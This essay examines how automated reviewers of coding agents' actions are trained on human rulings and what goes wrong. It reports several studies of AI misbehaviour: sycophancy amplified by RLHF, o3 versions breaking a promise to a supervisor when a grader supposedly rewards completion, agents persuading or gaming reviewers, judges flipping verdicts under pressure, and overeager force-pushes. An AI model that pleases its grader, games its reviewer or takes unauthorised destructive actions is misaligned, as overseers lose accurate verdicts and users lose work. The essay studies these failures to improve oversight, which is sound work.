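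Automation bias also makes an automated reviewer look better than it is. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowdworkers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people tagged each excerpt, and the majority decided. The majority's tags had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's when the workers had no assistance, and between 81% and 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's own tags were the same in both comparisons, but its F1 score, a measure that penalises both wrong tags and missed ones, rose from 0.47 against the unassisted tags to 0.79 against the assisted ones. The themes were open to interpretation, so some of the workers may have been right to change their minds, but the higher score is not independent evidence that GPT-4 was good at the task.

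The same thing can happen with the 500 escalated requests. Suppose the reviewer recommends a decision on each and is right on 350. A person who is right 88% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, corrects 132 of its 150 errors. If she copies the recommendation on a random half of the cases, she corrects only 66. Copying also raises her agreement with the reviewer from 65% to 83%. An operator who treated her rulings as correct answers would think the reviewer was 83% accurate when it was 70% accurate.

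### Closed pipelines

*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies systems in which the people who take the escalated cases also supply the training labels. It calls such a pipeline closed because no correct answers enter it from outside. The system includes a classifier and a component that weights each person's judgement. After each case, training treats the pipeline's own answer as correct, raising the weight of the people who agreed with it and lowering the weight of the others.

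They show that this training can't be expected to remove a bias that most of the people share. Suppose 80% of moderators judge posts in dialect B perfectly but are right only half the time on posts in dialect A, and the other 20% have the opposite weakness. If each post goes to a random moderator, the rulings are right on 60% of posts in dialect A and 90% in dialect B. In general, if a share α of the moderators is weak on dialect A and the rest are weak on dialect B, accuracy is α − 0.5 higher on dialect B, which here is 30 points.

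Now train on one post in dialect A. Whoever receives the post supplies the label, so her ruling always counts as correct and her weight goes up. There is a 20% chance that she is good at dialect A, in which case the system's accuracy on that dialect rises by an amount proportional to 0.8. There is an 80% chance that she is one of the weak moderators, in which case it falls by an amount proportional to 0.2. The expected change is

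0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.

The expected gap stays at 30 points as more posts come in, because the training data contains no information about who was right. The gap can still widen or narrow in a single run. A moderator who gains weight receives more posts, so early chance gains can compound.

This calculation assumes that one moderator rules on each post. A large panel voting by majority could be more accurate if the weak moderators' mistakes were independent, since on average 60% of the votes on dialect A would be right. Voting would not help if those moderators all misread the dialect in the same way.

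Keswani and colleagues' remedy is to start with some information about which moderators are good at judging which kinds of post. A moderation company could ask its moderators which dialects they write in, or test them on a small set of posts with known answers. The system first sends posts to the moderators who seem best suited to them, and training then adjusts the weight given to each moderator. Training can also identify good moderators whom the initial information missed, provided that most of the starting weight for that kind of post is on accurate people.

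A test of the method used 25,000 Twitter posts and 40 simulated moderators, 30 of them better at standard English and 10 better at African-American English. With two suitable moderators identified for each dialect, the system was 82% accurate, compared with 79% for randomly chosen panels, and the accuracy gap between the dialects was 16 points instead of 21. These gains are modest, and no real moderators took part. The method is also hard to apply to coding agents, because the programmer usually rules on her own agent's requests and there is nobody else to send them to.

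### Context the reviewer lacks

Defenders of human rulings can reply that some apparent mistakes are correct decisions based on facts the reviewer never saw. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from medicine and social work. A physician may have a test result that is missing from the model's data, and a social worker may have learned something important over the phone. Someone who checked their decisions only against the recorded data could wrongly conclude that they had erred.

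This is a good reason to value people's judgement, though it probably doesn't explain Anthropic's result. The testers worked in an environment prepared for the study, so they are unlikely to have known anything that made a clearly dangerous command safe.

Another of Keswani and colleagues' simulations supports escalating cases more than it supports training on the rulings. In half the cases, the classifier's data lacked the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, so no classifier using that data could have been more than 75% accurate overall. The full system reached 92% accuracy, and 99% on those cases, because it learned to send most of them to a simulated expert who always knew the answer. Training on the expert's answers could not have taught the classifier to decide those cases itself.

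Sometimes the operator can give the reviewer the missing facts instead. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Claude Code's classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. When tested on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. An operator can't supply facts that only the programmer knows unless the programmer writes them down.

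## Predicting approval and pleasing the approver

If an operator trains a reviewer on thousands of rulings with error rates like those above, the reviewer gets better at predicting what people will rule, but it gets better at applying the policy only where those rulings are correct. Where they are wrong, more training makes it copy the mistakes more exactly.

### What a model learns from rulings

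Models that output probabilities usually learn by minimising log loss. For each past case, the model gives a probability q that the person approved. The penalty is −log q if she did and −log(1 − q) if she didn't, so a confident wrong prediction costs a lot. Now take all the cases that look the same to the model, and let r be the share of them that people approved. The average penalty on those cases is

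−r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q).

Its slope is −r/q + (1 − r)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = r. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training therefore converges on

P(person approves | what the model sees).

The operator wants a different quantity:

P(action is acceptable | what the model sees).

The correct answer appears nowhere in the penalty, so it can influence the model only through the rulings.

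To see how far apart the two can be, let a be the share of these cases that are acceptable. Suppose people approve a share u of the acceptable ones and a share v of the unacceptable ones. Then

r = ua + v(1 − a).

This equals *a* if people make no mistakes, or if wrong denials and wrong approvals cancel out among cases that look alike to the model. The model's lack of information does not alone make the two differ. Suppose a programmer knows which databases are test copies and always rules correctly on requests to delete them. A model that can't tell test copies from other databases will still learn how often such deletions are acceptable, provided the rulings cover a representative sample of requests.

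A person's mistakes do limited damage if her error rates on harmless and harmful requests don't vary with the type of request. The careful person in the invented example approved 90% of harmless requests and 20% of harmful ones, so a model trained on her rulings would converge on an approval probability of 0.2 + 0.7a, where a is the probability that the request is harmless. It would give even a certainly harmful request a 20% chance of approval, but it would still rank requests in the right order, and an operator who knew her error rates could recover a from the scores.

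The damage is worse if people make more mistakes on some kinds of request than on others. Suppose people can judge a deletion command from its text, but can't see what a setup script contains:

| Request | Acceptable | Approval if acceptable | Approval if harmful | What the model learns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deletion command | 70% | 95% | 10% | 69.5% |
| Setup script | 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

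The model's scores for the deletions are almost exactly right, because the mistakes nearly cancel out. But it has in effect learned to approve whatever people can't check, so it rates the scripts as much safer than the deletions when the scripts are more dangerous. Applying a single correction to all the scores can't fix this, because their order is wrong.

Agreement with approvals can be a useful measurement without being a good training target, because a reviewer that approved everything would agree with every approval. Trębacz and colleagues use Auto-review's agreement with users' approvals only to measure convenience, and they test safety separately on dangerous actions.

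### Human simulators and direct translators

In the setup-script example, neither the person nor the model can see the danger. A harder problem arises when the model has evidence of danger that the person lacks. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. The designers also want it to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, so they add a component called the reporter. They train the reporter on the answers people give after watching the videos.

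Christiano and colleagues contrast two reporters that this training might produce. A "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers as long as the video is accurate. If a thief tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there.

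A coding agent's reviewer can face the same choice. Suppose an agent asks to reset a database named "staging", a name normally used for a test copy. The programmer sees only that command. The reviewer also sees an earlier step in which the agent changed a settings file so that "staging" now refers to the live customer database. The training data contains 1,000 requests to reset "staging". The programmers approved all of them, including 20 in which the name did not refer to a test copy.

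A direct translator would deny the 20 dangerous resets, and a human simulator would approve them. If each gives 99% probability to its own answer, a model's penalty is about 0.01 for each ruling it matches and 4.6 for each it doesn't. The direct translator's total is about 102 and the human simulator's is about 10, so training favours the simulator. If the operator removes the 20 cases, the two are tied, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would then find. If someone who has read the whole transcript rules on the 20 cases again, the totals are reversed and training favours the direct translator.

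Giving the people who rule better evidence therefore helps, but it may not fully solve the problem. The model could learn to simulate a person who reads the whole transcript, and would then fail on cases that mislead her too. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of enriching the training data and find a counterexample to each. Changing the training objective also has problems. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, on the theory that a human simulator's answers would vary less. The Alignment Research Center replies in *ELK prize results* that a human simulator could use the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers, which would make its answers vary without making them honest.

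These are worst-case arguments about powerful future systems, and they don't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. But the problem can arise even in a less powerful reviewer if it sometimes detects dangers that people miss, as Anthropic's classifier did 800 times in the trial with paid testers.

### When approval is the correct answer

A serious objection to this is that much of a coding reviewer's job is to judge what the user wants, and the user is the authority on that. When the question is whether the user wanted something, her informed wish is the correct answer, so a reviewer that learns to predict it is learning the task.

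Existing reviewers depend on users' wishes. OpenAI says Codex's reviewer can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one if the user has sufficiently authorised it. Anthropic tried a version of its classifier that saw the agent's actions but not the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions of any, but also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The objection succeeds for questions of authorisation, with two qualifications. First, the wish has to be informed, and a quick approval of an unread prompt is poor evidence that it was. Second, a prediction that someone would consent is different from consent. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. A programmer who would approve an action 95% of the time hasn't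 approved it, and if an unwanted action is 100 times as bad as a prompt, as in the earlier example, the 5% chance that she would refuse is reason enough to ask.

The objection fails for questions of harm or fact. The programmer's approval doesn't change whether a script uploads passwords. She also can't consent for other people whose work or data the action would affect.

Many requests raise both kinds of question. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), a set of code changes submitted for others to review. The agent tidies the changes and asks to force-push them, which would replace the branch's stored history and could erase changes that a colleague has added in the meantime. This raises a question of authorisation, whether the programmer wanted the history rewritten, and a question of fact, whether a colleague's work is on the branch.

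Suppose 100 programmers get this request and 90 approve it. On 8 of those 90 branches, a colleague has added work that the programmer doesn't know about. A reviewer trained on the rulings will correctly predict that such requests have a 90% chance of approval. But the programmers who approved those 8 would presumably have refused if they had known about the added work, so only 82 of the requests were acceptable. The rulings don't show this difference unless the operator separately records whether the programmer wanted the action and whether she had checked what it would affect.

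### Mistaking vague requests for consent

Anthropic lists force-pushing after "clean up the PR" as an example of its classifier's mistakes. The 17% miss rate reported earlier comes from about nine misses among 52 real overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence", such as a vague request, without checking that it covered everything the action could damage.

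These were mistakes about authorisation, where predicting approval is supposed to be the right task. A request to "clean up the PR" does make it more likely that the user would approve a force-push, but the classifier wrongly treated that evidence as conclusive. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix they found did more harm than good.

Feedback from rulings probably didn't cause these misses. Anthropic's classifier is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions, and Anthropic doesn't describe training it on users' approvals. But such training could make the problem worse, because the data would contain many vague requests followed by risky actions that someone approved. Examples that are mostly approvals can also make a reviewer more lenient in general.

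Part of the difficulty may be that the reviewing models aren't capable enough. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what users intended. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions in OpenAI's tests, but those cases were synthetic, so we can't conclude from them that Auto-review is better than Anthropic's classifier on real ones.

### Whom a reviewer could please

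A model that predicts approval estimates what someone else will decide, and an operator who knows this can treat its output as an estimate. A sycophantic reviewer goes further and changes its own verdict to suit someone, which makes the verdict less accurate.

A reviewer could please the person who rules on escalated cases, the user, or the agent making the request. In Codex and Claude Code, the programmer is normally both the user and the person who rules. In a company where security staff rule on escalated cases, the staff may want to block an action that the user wants to allow. On a social network, moderators rule on posts that other people wrote. A reviewer that learns to please moderators will copy their habits, including strict ones, while one that learns to please users will tend to approve whatever lets them continue.

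An agent can influence a reviewer by arguing with it, so Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the classifier's input. Otherwise the agent might write that an action "is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and the classifier might accept the claim. In tests by Anthropic's engineers, a version that included the agent's messages and the output of its tools did worse on the overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues keep the reviewer separate from the coding agent partly because training an agent to complete tasks pushes it to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. They also monitor Codex for attempts to game the reviewer.

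Training a reviewer on human rulings can reintroduce the agent's influence. If an agent describes its actions persuasively, people may approve more of them. A reviewer that reads the same descriptions will learn that persuasive wording predicts approval. Removing the descriptions from the reviewer's input stops it from learning that cue, but the mistaken approvals remain in the training data, and the reviewer will learn other cues that predict them.

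### Imitation and reinforcement

How an operator trains on rulings also affects the risk of sycophancy. In supervised imitation, the model learns to predict rulings that people have already made. Its outputs can't change those rulings, so the best it can do is match how often people approve each kind of request. It learns their mistakes too, but the training doesn't reward it for exaggerating them.

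In reinforcement learning, the reviewer gives a verdict and the operator rewards it when the person agrees. Suppose people approve 70% of a certain kind of request. A reviewer that approves 70% of them at random will match the human ruling 58% of the time, while one that approves all of them will match it 70% of the time. Rewarding agreement therefore trains the reviewer to always give the majority's verdict, so its verdicts no longer reflect the 30% disagreement that might have justified an escalation.

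An operator can avoid that problem by rewarding accurate probabilities instead of verdicts that match human rulings. It is harder to avoid the other problem, which arises when people see the reviewer's verdict and explanation before they rule. The reviewer can then increase agreement by being more persuasive. Since people often follow wrong recommendations, training could reward a confident explanation of a wrong verdict.

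*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how reinforcement can magnify a small bias in human feedback. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins with people comparing pairs of answers. A separate reward model learns to score answers the way people would, and the assistant then learns to produce answers with high scores. In the idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Here the reward is the answer's score, and β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards.

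For example, suppose the user holds a false belief and people prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 60% of the time. If, for simplicity, all agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers get another, the difference between the two rewards in the usual model of comparisons is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 1.5 to the power of β. If the assistant agreed 30% of the time before training, it will agree 39% of the time when β is 1, 76% when β is 5 and 96% when β is 10. A model that only predicted people's preferences would stay at 60%.

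Shapira and colleagues also measured the rewards in practice. They took factual questions, added signs that the user held a mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common. On the rest it made sycophancy less common, so optimising for human preferences can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers people reward.

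Shapira and colleagues experimented on assistants and reward models, not reviewers of agents' actions. But one of their conjectures, which they did not test, applies closely to coding agents. They suggest that sycophancy will be worse if the person who wrote a request also labels the responses, because she may believe the misconception in her request. A programmer who rules on her own agent's actions is in the same position.

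They also propose a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 30%. But to use the correction, an operator must already know which beliefs are false, and an operator who has only rulings doesn't know that.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Researchers had found signs of this problem in assistants well before 2026. Shapira and colleagues cite work from 2022 onwards in which sycophancy often increased after preference training and with model size. They also cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

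The best-known case in a deployed product is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

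OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

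Operators of reviewers may learn more from how OpenAI missed the problem. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Asking users whether they like a model is unlikely to reveal that it has become too eager to please them. Similarly, if users override a reviewer less often, it might have become more accurate, or it might have started to approve whatever they want.

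Sycophancy can also build up during a conversation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models in conversations where the user agreed or disagreed with a claim. The share of responses that matched the user's position rose from 22% at the start to 71% at the end in one type of conversation, and from 41% to 78% in the other.

These results come from assistants in conversation with users, and a reviewer may behave differently because it isn't part of the conversation it judges. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models judged the same conduct more harshly as independent evaluators than when the person responsible was talking to them. For example, one model, as an evaluator, said it was unethical not to disclose a connection to a defendant, but it was much gentler when replying to the person who had failed to disclose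 it. The models were gentler still when they had information about the user's emotions, such as sadness. This is a reason to give the reviewer the user's messages as evidence instead of having the user address it directly.

### Models that side with their grader

A model may also learn to please whatever scores it during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In the paper, a model's grader is the automated process that scores its outputs. A model that aims to satisfy the grader is hard to distinguish from one that aims to do what its developers intend, because the grader normally rewards what the developers intend.

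To separate the two, the researchers gave the model false beliefs about what different parties wanted. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred, say, double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies followed the grader's supposed preference, the model was favoring the grader over users. The researchers ran the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with fictional European law as a control.

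They did this for four versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two. The balance between the other parties changed much less.

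The researchers then tried a conflict over honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but breaking the promise would let it finish the task. The results were:

| Version of o3 | Broke promise if grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke promise if grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership and the grader as having opposite preferences. The late version was therefore most honest when the documents said that the leadership wanted completed tasks and the grader rewarded honesty. The 87% was close to that version's rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

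Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests were also more sensitive to the grader's preferences. On a question of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was 33 percentage points before it learned to cheat and 86 afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues studied models that a grader scores, not models that review other agents' actions. Their evidence of an increase also comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. But if an operator rewards a reviewer for agreeing with human rulings, the person who makes those rulings becomes its grader. If the reviewer develops the same tendency, it may give the verdict it believes that person rewards, even when it has evidence that the person is wrong or that the verdict conflicts with the policy. Supervised imitation doesn't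 reward the reviewer for agreement, so this result gives less reason to worry about that method.

The agent under review can likewise learn to please the reviewer. If it learns which requests get through, it might describe dangerous actions in ways the reviewer tends to accept. That would make the reviewer less reliable even if the reviewer's training never changed.

### Sycophancy in language-model judges

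Studies of language models as judges are closer to the case of an automated reviewer. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 such judges on pairs of answers that people had ranked. A language model rewrote each pair so that the worse answer agreed with or flattered the user and the better one didn't. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better, and 295 pairs passed. The researchers counted how often a judge that had chosen the better answer in the original pair switched to the worse one after the rewrite.

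The rates ranged from 8.1% to 50.3%. Some examples:

| Judge | Type | Accuracy before rewriting | Correct choices reversed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model with a prompt | 88.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | General model with a prompt | 74.2% | 26.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 83.7% | 10.5% |
| Selene-1-Mini | Fine-tuned for judging | 74.6% | 30.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned for judging | 67.5% | 50.3% |

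The judges fine-tuned to write verdicts generally did worse than general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may lead judges to rely on superficial cues. But the fine-tuned judges were small, and the general-purpose group included much stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

The two Qwen3-8B rows show the opposite pattern. The Skywork reward model, which its developers trained on a large and carefully filtered set of preferences, reversed far fewer correct choices than the general Qwen3-8B model. This comparison isn't clean either, because one model gives its verdicts as scores and the other as text. Still, it suggests that training on human judgements need not make a judge sycophantic, and that the quality of those judgements matters a great deal.

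High accuracy on ordinary cases did not reliably indicate resistance to bias. Zhou and colleagues found that two reward models were both about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but across all the biases tested, one reversed 11.4% of its correct choices and the other 23.3%. An operator who checks only whether feedback has improved a reviewer's average accuracy could miss an increase in sycophancy.

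Zhou and colleagues measured whether judges favour answers that please the user. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta measured whether judges give in when challenged. They tested nine recent models on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a response was safe or whether AI had written a text. After each verdict, the researchers expressed doubt, made a counterargument, cited an expert or claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. In other trials, another language model argued against the verdict for ten turns, adapting to the judge's replies.

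The judges changed their verdicts 25–71% of the time under the scripted challenges and 62–91% of the time against the adaptive persuader. Asking again without any challenge, or making trivial changes to the prompt, changed only 2–9% of verdicts. Some models were much easier to sway than others. Averaged over the scripted challenges, a single objection changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

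Where the correct answer was known, 56–63% of judges' verdict changes under scripted challenges were from right to wrong, as were 70% under the adaptive persuader. A judge that was right 60% of the time and changed its verdicts at random would also go from right to wrong in 60% of its changes. The scripted results therefore show that the challenges gave judges little help in finding their mistakes, but not necessarily that they pushed judges towards error. Judges choosing between two verdicts, such as safe and unsafe, moved more often towards the restrictive one, while judges using a five-point scale moved more often towards the permissive end.

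The Meta researchers chose borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the rates under scripted challenges were 5 to 13 points lower, though the adaptive persuader did just as well. Judges were easiest to sway on items where the nine models had disagreed from the start. A reviewer should escalate cases like these, so it may be most open to persuasion on the same cases that produce rulings for training.

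The Meta researchers point out that most automated judges never receive a reply to their verdicts. An agent that can revise and resubmit a denied request has some opportunity to apply pressure, although Claude Code's classifier doesn't see the agent's arguments. Codex and Claude Code also restrict how long an agent can keep trying, with a limit of three denials in a row.

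## What escalated cases cannot show

Even a person who made no mistakes could rule only on the cases she received. In the invented example, the reviewer escalated 500 of 10,000 requests, including 100 of the 300 harmful ones, and approved 40 other harmful ones. If 10,000 similar requests arrived every month for a year, the operator would collect 6,000 rulings, but none would cover the 480 harmful requests the reviewer approved.

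### Bail and selective labels

A dataset has selective labels when an earlier decision determined which cases have a recorded answer. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) explains this with bail. The court learns whether a defendant would come back for his hearing only if a judge releases him, so a model trained on the known outcomes learns only from defendants whom judges released.

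Let X be what the model sees, Y the correct answer, and S = 1 for cases that have a label. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, training on labelled cases estimates

P(Y | X, S = 1),

while the operator wants P(Y | X). Selective labels also make it hard to test a new system against the old one, because the test data come from the old one's decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the core problem in such evaluations.

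Escalating a request corresponds to releasing a defendant on bail, since each decision produces a label. But in bail cases labels are missing only for the defendants judges consider risky, while a reviewer with two thresholds gets no labels for requests it confidently classifies as either harmless or harmful. A ruling is also weaker evidence than a bail outcome, because it is another judgement rather than an observed fact such as whether the defendant returned to court.

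### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical statisticians studied the same problem decades earlier, and Begg and Greenes named it verification bias in 1983. Doctors confirm a diagnosis mostly in patients who already look ill, which distorts estimates of the first test's accuracy.

Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, works through the results of a test on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. The test detects 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy people. Doctors then check everyone who tested positive but only a tenth of those who tested negative, so they find about 2 of the 20 sick people whom the test missed. The test caught 80 of the 82 confirmed cases in their records, so its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, appears to be 98% when it is really 80%. The share of healthy people it clears appears to be 47% when it is 90%, because most of the healthy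 people who tested negative never enter the records.

An automated reviewer would look even better, because people check none of its approvals. The only harmful requests with rulings are ones it did not approve, so from the rulings alone it appears to approve no harmful requests. In the example, it approves 40 of 300, or 13%.

Begg and Greenes's correction estimates the rate of disease among patients whose test results were checked, separately for positive and negative results, then applies each rate to everyone with that result. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had a heart ultrasound. Only 78 of them had the definitive test. The correction lowered the ultrasound's estimated sensitivity from 74.1% to 24.0%.

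Even the corrected figure depends on the assumption that the 28 negatives whom doctors checked were typical of all 407, which may be false because doctors probably picked the ones who worried them most. Without any assumption about the unchecked patients, the records show only that sensitivity is between about 10% and 83%.

Selection does not distort every measure. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the share of positives who are ill is unbiased if doctors decide whom to check from the test result alone, but not if they also use other information about the patient. For a reviewer, the corresponding measure is the share of requests scored at, say, 30% that are harmful. If escalation depends only on the score, accurate rulings measure calibration without bias at any score that leads to escalation.

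### When the model sees what drove the selection

Suppose the reviewer's inputs completely determine which requests it escalates. It then escalates either all or none of the requests with the same inputs, so P(Y | X, S = 1) equals P(Y | X) wherever there are rulings. If the model is also well specified, meaning that it can represent the true relationship between its inputs and harm, it can learn that relationship from escalated requests and apply it correctly to the others. Its estimates will be less precise far from the escalated range, but not systematically wrong.

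A misspecified model can fit the rulings perfectly and still be wrong about cases that were not escalated. Suppose the reviewer escalates commands that delete between 10 and 100 files, and approves smaller deletions. Among the escalated commands, 10% of those that delete 10 files are harmful, and the rate rises by about 6 percentage points with each doubling, reaching 30% at 100 files. A model that extends this trend downwards predicts a rate below zero for a single file, so it treats single-file deletions as safe. But perhaps 2% of them are harmful, because the file is sometimes a database. A more flexible model might do no better, since none of the rulings cover single-file deletions.

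De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Call workers there decide which reports to investigate, and the county learns whether a child needed to leave home only if the report is investigated. A model trained on investigated reports gave fairly low risks to the reports that workers almost always dismissed, which was reassuring. The researchers then altered the data by marking every report as dismissed and harmless if its predicted chance of investigation was 90% or less. This time the model overestimated the risk of reports that workers would confidently dismiss, and testing it only on investigated reports did not reveal the error.

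De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' consistency to fill the gap. Their method records a report as harmless if workers would investigate fewer than 5% of similar reports. This works if experts who consistently agree are usually right. The equivalent for an automated reviewer would be to record its confident approvals as harmless, which would put the 40 missed harms into the training data as examples of safe requests. The reviewer's consistency would also be poor evidence that its approvals were right, because a single model made all 9,300 of them.

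Medical researchers often make a similar assumption by recording untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, point out that doctors test women too rarely for heart disease. A model trained on such records may therefore recommend fewer tests for women, which would widen the gap in the records.

### When selection depends on something the model cannot see

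In Codex, the agent often decides whether to look for a safer path or ask the user, and the automated reviewer doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. On Facebook, users' reports help determine which posts human moderators review. In both systems, people rule on cases that agents or users helped select using information the automated reviewer may lack.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead a model that predicts acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Doctors confirm the condition with an invasive test of the heart's arteries. Some forms show clearly on an ECG and others may not show at all. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets the invasive test only if something else worries her doctor, such as her symptoms or a blood result. The model's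 only input is the ECG, so it learns from the tested patients that a normal-looking ECG often goes with disease.

In the most selective version of their simulation, the ECG cannot reveal 70% of the cases of disease, but most of those patients have another warning sign that leads doctors to test them. The simulation's settings imply these rates of disease:

| ECG | All patients | Tested patients | Untested patients |
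|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No signs of disease | 35% | 75% | 14% |
| Strongest signs of disease | 56% | 56% | 56% |

Doctors test 90% of patients with the strongest signs regardless of anything else, so selection doesn't affect the second row. But a model that learned the tested patients' rates perfectly would rank untested patients in the wrong order.

The researchers found a similar reversal in real patients. They used AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three models trained on tested patients at an urban hospital had AUROCs between 0.740 and 0.770 for predicting which of these patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery. For untested patients, the researchers used serious cardiovascular events in the next 30 days as a substitute for the missing diagnosis, and the same models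 had AUROCs between 0.381 and 0.478.

Performance on the untested patients depended heavily on which diagnosis a model was trained to predict. The researchers trained further models on Chongqing data in which every patient had undergone the invasive test. Models that predicted three types of heart attack scored between 0.680 and 0.709 on the untested patients. A model that predicted unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. Among the untested patients, 5.7% of the tenth to whom this model gave the highest scores had a serious event, compared with 34.3% of the lowest tenth.

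The change of outcome may explain some of this. The angina model also predicted serious events among tested patients worse than guessing would, with an AUROC of 0.402, so selection for testing probably isn't the whole cause.

A coding reviewer could make the same mistake. If the agent brings ordinary-looking commands to the user only when its hidden reasoning has found a problem, users will deny many of them, and a reviewer trained on those rulings will become more likely to reject ordinary-looking commands in general. Schubert and colleagues avoided the problem by training on forms of disease that an ECG can show. An operator could likewise train only on rulings whose reasons appear in the transcript, but people would have to record their reasons.

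### Weighting and overlap

The standard correction for selection gives more weight to labelled cases of a kind that seldom gets a label. Let e(x) be the chance that a request with features x gets a ruling. Inverse-probability weighting gives each ruling a weight of 1/e(x). The estimated share of harmful requests among all n requests is then

(1/n) × Σ yᵢ/e(xᵢ),

where the sum covers the requests with rulings, and yᵢ is 1 if request i is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If people rule on one in ten requests of some kind, each ruling counts for ten. In Alonzo's example, the 2 sick people whom doctors found among the negatives count as 20, which brings the sensitivity back to 80%.

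Weighting the cases works only if the operator knows everything that affects both selection and harm. In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, weights calculated from the ECG alone left the AUROC for untested patients at 0.378. Weights based on the true chances of testing, including the effect of the warning sign, raised it to 0.638.

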